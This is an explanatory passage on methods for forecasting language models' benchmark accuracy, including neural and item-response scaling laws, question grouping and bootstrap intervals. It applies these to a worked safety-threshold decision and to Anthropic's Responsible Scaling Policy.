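Newer forecasting methods have reduced the average error in predicted accuracy to about 2 points in their own tests, mostly by replacing the single fixed curve from loss to accuracy. They work best once the target model's training has begun, or when the forecaster has results from stronger models. Where the curve is steep, a developer also needs to know the range of likely results. A forecast 20 points below a safety threshold can still leave a one in five chance that the finished model will cross it.

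### Learning from other training runs

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the sigmoid with a small neural network trained on past runs to predict how accuracy develops. Its main inputs are the current run's accuracy on the task so far and the amount of compute between measurements. It also takes the probabilities that the language model currently assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out web text. Averaging them into a single loss would discard their spread, which may differ between two models with the same average loss.

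The network predicts five percentiles of the future accuracy, from the 10th to the 90th, and the median serves as the forecast. In training, if y is the true accuracy and q is the prediction for percentile τ, the penalty is τ(y − q) when y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) when it is below. For the 90th percentile, a result above the prediction is penalized nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the network learns to place that prediction where only about a tenth of results exceed it.

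The training data came from 144 DataDecide runs, which covered models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 text collections. Each run was measured on 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 accuracy histories. The researchers tested the network on runs with a new random seed, on a text collection they had withheld, on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a partly different architecture. Given the first fifth of each run, the network forecast the rest with a mean absolute error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for sigmoids fitted to each task.

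Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The sigmoids received the true future loss, so their 3.56 points of error come only from the curve, whereas a real two-step forecast would also have an error in the loss. The network received a fifth of the accuracy results from the run being forecast, while the sigmoids received none. A version of the network that used only this accuracy history achieved about 90 percent of the improvement, and the token probabilities contributed the rest, roughly 0.16 points.

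But an accuracy history isn't enough by itself. A general-purpose network for extending learning curves, not trained on language model runs, was given the same first fifth and did about as well as the sigmoids. The sigmoids were about four times less accurate on Pythia and the unusual OLMo model than on runs that differed only in their seed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how language models typically improve and then adjusting to the particular run.

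The size of the gain depends on the task. On HellaSwag, the error fell from 4.0 points to 0.5, while on BoolQ it fell only from 6.5 to 5.3. The ranges were slightly too narrow overall. The interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80 percent of results but contained 77.6 percent. Even when overall coverage is close to the target, the ranges can be too narrow on some tasks and too wide on others.

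This method can't help a developer decide whether to start a training run, because it needs the first part of that run. The tested forecasts began a fifth of the way through a run, so they extrapolated by only a factor of five, whereas Bhagia and colleagues' targets used 80 to 190 times the compute of their largest ladder run. The tests covered only tasks in which the model chooses an answer, so they provide little evidence about mathematics or programming problems with written answers.

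### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response theory comes from human testing, where examiners often want to compare people who answered different questions. It gives each test taker an ability θ, and each question a difficulty z and a discrimination d. Discrimination measures how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

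*Item Response Scaling Laws* treats model checkpoints as the test takers. The researchers found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A forecaster can therefore extend that line to the target model's compute and average p over the benchmark's questions.

The item response version gives a steadier fit because it has fewer parameters to estimate from the ladder models. It fits only the slope and intercept of the ability line, since the item difficulties and discriminations come from the answers of earlier models. The two-step forecast in the same paper has seven parameters for each combination of benchmark and training recipe.

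Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and the other half a difficulty of 3, all with a discrimination of 1. A ladder model with an ability of −1 would have an average success probability of 14 percent. If the line predicts an ability of 2 for the target, the forecast is 57 percent. The forecaster doesn't have to guess the upper part of the curve from weak models, because the known difficulties fix its shape. An error in the ability forecast would still matter, since a true ability of 2.3 would make the result almost 5 points higher.

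The researchers fitted the probability that each model gave to the correct answer instead of recording only whether it was right. In a simulation of the simplest version, which leaves out discrimination, probabilities from two test takers were enough to recover the question difficulties almost exactly, compared with at least 64 test takers when answers were scored only as right or wrong.

They then tried the method on the DataDecide models. They used five of the 25 text collections to estimate the question parameters and the other 20 for testing, with only 50 questions per benchmark. They measured the gain by how well the method ranked the collections, not in points of accuracy. The method matched the best traditional forecast on ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and MMLU, and did better on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Social IQa. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, they found no useful trend.

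The method failed on HellaSwag, where a better forecast would help most because the benchmark had the steepest of Bhagia and colleagues' eight curves. HellaSwag's questions provided little information about differences in ability. The method also requires earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and its main version forecasts the probability of the correct answer, which a developer would still have to convert into accuracy.

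### Grouping questions that improve together

Xu and colleagues also work with individual questions but sort them into groups before fitting curves. A model with a loss of L nats on an answer produces that answer with probability exp(−L). Two questions with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 nats have an average success rate of 34 percent, while a single question with the average loss of 1.5 nats has a success rate of 22 percent. A formula that is correct for every question can therefore give the wrong accuracy when applied to the average loss of a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

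To find similar questions, the researchers had each small model answer every question 100 times. They grouped questions whose success rates rose in similar ways with model size, then fitted a separate curve to each group:

accuracy(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−a·C^(−b) − c)

In the formula for each group's curve, C is the training compute, g is the success rate from guessing, and c limits how high the curve can go. The method drops groups of questions that showed no improvement or whose curves looked unreliable, then forecasts accuracy on the remaining questions. It converts this forecast into accuracy on the full benchmark using a separate smooth curve fitted to the results of existing models.

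For the 70-billion-parameter target, the average error was 1.55 points and the largest on any benchmark was 2.7, compared with a largest error of 9.4 for the two-step method. Some of this improvement came from forecasting accuracy directly from compute, since the best direct forecast without groups had an average error of 3.1 points. Grouping lowered that average to 2.2, and the remaining reduction came from converting the forecast for the predictable questions into one for the full benchmark.

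The figure of 1.55 points may be a little optimistic, because the researchers compared several ways of grouping on the same target. Two standard grouping algorithms gave average errors of 2.5 and 3.1 points. Grouping's advantage over the two-step method also nearly disappeared when they applied the groups to their mixture-of-experts model. On the six benchmarks with results for both, errors averaged 3.5 points with grouping and 3.7 with the two-step method.

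The last conversion is the most questionable step for a developer at the frontier. On BBH, only 53 percent of the questions were in the predictable groups. The researchers based the forecast for the others on the relationship between existing models' scores on the two sets of questions. To determine that relationship, they often used an outside model as large as 72 billion parameters, which a frontier developer can't do.

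### Less noise in the measurements

All of these methods depend on the ladder models' scores, which fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging over checkpoints can remove random fluctuations, although it can't correct a trend that is wrong. When Heineman and colleagues averaged each ladder model's results over its last few checkpoints, the forecast error fell on 20 of 30 benchmarks. For task loss, the error fell from 7.5 to 3.9 percent on GSM8K but stayed at 8.4 percent on ARC-Challenge.

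Another method is to forecast task loss instead of accuracy. This lowered the error on 73 percent of the benchmarks, and on the programming benchmark MBPP the error fell from 23.6 to 1.0 percent. The method is useful for comparing training recipes on tasks that small models can't yet do. It helps less with forecasting accuracy, because that forecast still includes the error from the curve that converts loss to accuracy.

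Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Ranking training corpora by the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios was more reliable than ranking them by all 57 subjects, by 2.6 percentage points. Signal means the spread of scores between models. Some of the noisy subjects also have faulty answer keys. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5 percent of the questions contain errors, ten are among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a developer with a threshold for the full benchmark can't apply it unchanged to a subset, which may be easier or harder.

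### What averaging over benchmarks can do

Averaging scores across benchmarks cancels independent errors but not a shared error in the loss forecast, and shared errors are probably common. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports that the abilities estimated from most of its benchmarks are strongly correlated. A training run that turns out worse than expected will therefore probably lower scores on many benchmarks.

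Averaging can still reduce the effect of a shared error if the benchmarks' curves are steep at different losses. Suppose five benchmarks each have a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent, a steepness k of 50 and a forecast loss of 1.00. The table compares two arrangements of their midpoints, both with a forecast average accuracy of 62.5 percent.

| Midpoints of the five curves | Average if the loss is as forecast | Average if every loss is 3% lower |
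|---|---|---|
| All at 1.00 | 62.5% | 86% |
| 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 | 62.5% | 71% |

Averaging accuracy across benchmarks reduces the effect of an error in the loss forecast only when the benchmarks' curves have different midpoints. In this example, the average is 9 points above the forecast when the midpoints are spread out, compared with 24 points when they are identical. With the midpoints spread out, two of the benchmarks are close to the floor or the ceiling, where the curve is flat, so the error barely changes their accuracy. The average behaves like a single benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty.

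Forecasts can fail on several similar tasks at once, so averaging those tasks may not reduce the error. Heineman and colleagues forecast the 13-billion-parameter model's scores from models of up to about 1 billion parameters. The relative error was 0.8 percent for the average of 19 knowledge tasks but 46 percent for the average of six mathematics tasks, which was higher than the 39 percent for GSM8K alone. Small models can solve almost none of the mathematics problems, so averaging the tasks adds no information about when scores will start to improve.

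Gadre and colleagues accurately forecast average performance across 17 tasks, but a safety team usually needs a forecast for one dangerous capability. That forecast can be uncertain even when the average is accurate.

### Forecasting an upper boundary

A finished model's accuracy also depends on post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a usable product, so two developers could start from similar base models and get very different scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore forecast an accuracy level that almost all models built with a given amount of pretraining compute stay below.

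One method estimates the 98th percentile of scores as a sigmoid function of log compute. It fits the curve with a smoothed version of the penalty in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*. At the 98th percentile, the penalty for a score above the curve is 49 times the penalty for one equally far below it. For base models with 10^24 FLOPs of pretraining, the estimated 98th percentile was 54 percent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

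Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve would hold for later models by dividing a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. A 2-point shortfall would still put 4 percent of models above the curve, twice as many as intended.

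The mathematics boundary didn't hold for newer models. The researchers used a related statistical model, which accounts for size and release date, to estimate what the best models with 13 billion parameters could achieve. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the estimate rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. A boundary fitted to older models can therefore become badly outdated when training methods improve, even if compute stays the same.

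The tests from one period to the next also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so they showed how well the boundary carried over to newer models of a similar scale but did not test it on larger ones. The upper boundary accounts for differences in post-training, but a developer planning the largest training run yet would still have to extrapolate to more compute.

### Building an interval

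Whatever method a forecaster uses, the result is more useful with a range. For a two-step forecast, simulation is a practical way to calculate one:

1. Draw a possible loss for the target model by adding a random error to the forecast. The errors should have the same spread as those of past forecasts over a similar distance.
2. Draw a possible loss-to-accuracy curve by picking ladder runs at random, with repeats allowed, and fitting the curve again. Statisticians call this a bootstrap.
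3. Put the drawn loss into the drawn curve to get an accuracy.
4. Simulate the test by giving the model that probability of success on each question.
5. Repeat several thousand times, sort the results, and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

In the second step, the forecaster should pick whole training runs instead of individual checkpoints. Neighboring checkpoints in a run are nearly the same model, so treating the roughly 1,400 checkpoints from Bhagia and colleagues' 16 runs as independent observations would make the curve look much more certain than it is.

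The simulation also assumes that errors in the loss and the curve are independent. If both steps use the same ladder, the forecaster can preserve any connection between the errors by refitting the power law to each random selection of runs. The random error added to the loss should then cover only the uncertainty that the refits don't capture, or the simulation will count some uncertainty twice.

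A bootstrap cannot show that the curve has the wrong shape. If every ladder model is at chance, every refitted curve will be flat, and the interval will be narrow but wrong. The forecaster can try several plausible shapes and include all of their results, but testing the intervals on finished models left out of the fit is better protection.

Testing whether intervals contain the results as often as they should requires many models. Correct 90 percent intervals should contain the results of about 18 out of 20 independent models, but by chance they will contain 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time. Bhagia and colleagues' study used two target models from one family, which can reveal only the most obvious faults. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* suggests combining its ranges with conformal prediction, a method that adjusts the width of an interval based on its misses on held-out cases. The method's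 guarantee of coverage depends on the new model resembling those cases, which is least certain when the model is larger than any before it.

### A threshold decision

Suppose a developer has decided to strengthen its safeguards before training any model that would score 60 percent or more on a test of a dangerous capability. The test has the hypothetical steep curve from earlier, with a floor of 25 percent, a ceiling of 100 percent and a k·L0 of 50. The forecast score is 40 percent.

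On the logit scale, where equal loss errors have equal effects, the forecast is −1.39 and the threshold is −0.13, a difference of 1.25 logits. Dividing by 50 gives 0.025, so the model will cross the threshold if its loss is lower than forecast by 2.5 percent of L0.

If the loss errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 percent of L0, or 1.5 logits, the chance of crossing the threshold is 20 percent. With a standard deviation of 1 percent, it is 0.6 percent. The slope formula would give 13 percent and 0.04 percent, which are too low because the curve gets steeper between the forecast and the threshold.

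The developer can also work backward from an acceptable risk. If ε is the standard deviation of the loss forecast as a share of L0, the highest safe forecast, in logits, is

logit of the threshold − z·k·L0·ε

Here z is 1.64 for a 5 percent chance of crossing and 2.33 for a 1 percent chance. The last two columns of the table convert the result into accuracy. A developer who accepts a 5 percent risk should prepare the safeguards if the forecast exceeds the figure in the fourth column.

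| Standard deviation of the loss | 95% range for a 40% forecast | Chance of reaching 60% | Highest forecast with a risk of 5% | Highest forecast with a risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26–87% | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2% | 28–73% | 11% | 36% | 31% |
| 1% | 31–55% | 0.6% | 46% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 35–47% | Practically 0 | 53% | 50% |

With a 3 percent loss error, keeping the risk to 1 percent means acting on any forecast above 27 percent, which is only 2 points better than guessing. On a test with 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 25 percent is about 2 points, so the developer could hardly distinguish such a forecast from chance. In practice, the developer would need the safeguards for almost every model. That may be acceptable if the safeguards are cheap, but otherwise the developer has a strong reason to improve the forecast.

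These figures assume that the curve is exactly right. If the midpoint of the curve has an error of 2 percent, the chance of crossing is 24 percent with a 3 percent loss error and 13 percent with a 1 percent loss error. A better loss forecast reduces the risk much less when the curve is uncertain.

The smallest probabilities are the least reliable. If the developer estimated the 1 percent standard deviation from only five earlier forecasts, the chance of crossing rises from 0.6 to 2.7 percent, because five errors give only a rough estimate of the true spread. With a 3 percent standard deviation, the same correction raises the chance only from 20 to 22 percent.

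### What a later checkpoint adds

Once training is underway, the developer can forecast the final loss from the run itself. Suppose this new forecast has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the original has one of 3 percent, and their errors are independent. Weighting each forecast by the inverse of its variance gives the new one 90 percent of the weight, and the combined standard deviation is 0.95 percent.

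If the new forecast agrees with the original, the chance of crossing the threshold falls from 20 percent to 0.4 percent. If it puts the final loss lower by 1.5 percent of L0, the accuracy forecast rises to 50 percent and the chance of crossing is 11 percent. In that case the developer has a much narrower range but still needs the safeguards if the acceptable risk is 5 percent. The new forecast also has to account for the late drop in the learning rate.

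A checkpoint's measured accuracy also helps to locate the curve for this particular model, but it helps much more once the model has begun to improve on the test. With 500 questions and a known steepness, a score of 33 percent locates the curve's midpoint with a standard deviation of about 0.6 percent of L0. With a score of 26 percent, the standard deviation is about 4 percent, which is worse than the 2 percent error assumed above. The developer therefore learns little about the curve from early checkpoints that score near chance, even though these leave the most time to prepare.

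### Forecasts in a safety framework

Real safety frameworks are less definite than this example. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 defines its thresholds by what a model could do, not by a benchmark score. One threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe its models as they are at the time of publication.

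Expectations play a role in one of the thresholds, which covers the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if, among other conditions, the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" AI progress at twice the earlier rate. This lets Anthropic act before progress accelerates, but the expectation is about the overall pace of progress, not a model's forecast score.

Earlier versions of the policy relied more on knowing how close a model was to a threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This is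 a safety margin like the one in the table, but it applies to an assessment of an existing model.

Even such assessments have been hard to interpret. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, a news article, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models seemed to be approaching a threshold but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. A forecast score would be more ambiguous because it would also include errors in the loss and the curve. Such a forecast could still give a developer an earlier reason to prepare safeguards if it came with a range and the developer had decided in advance how much risk to accept.
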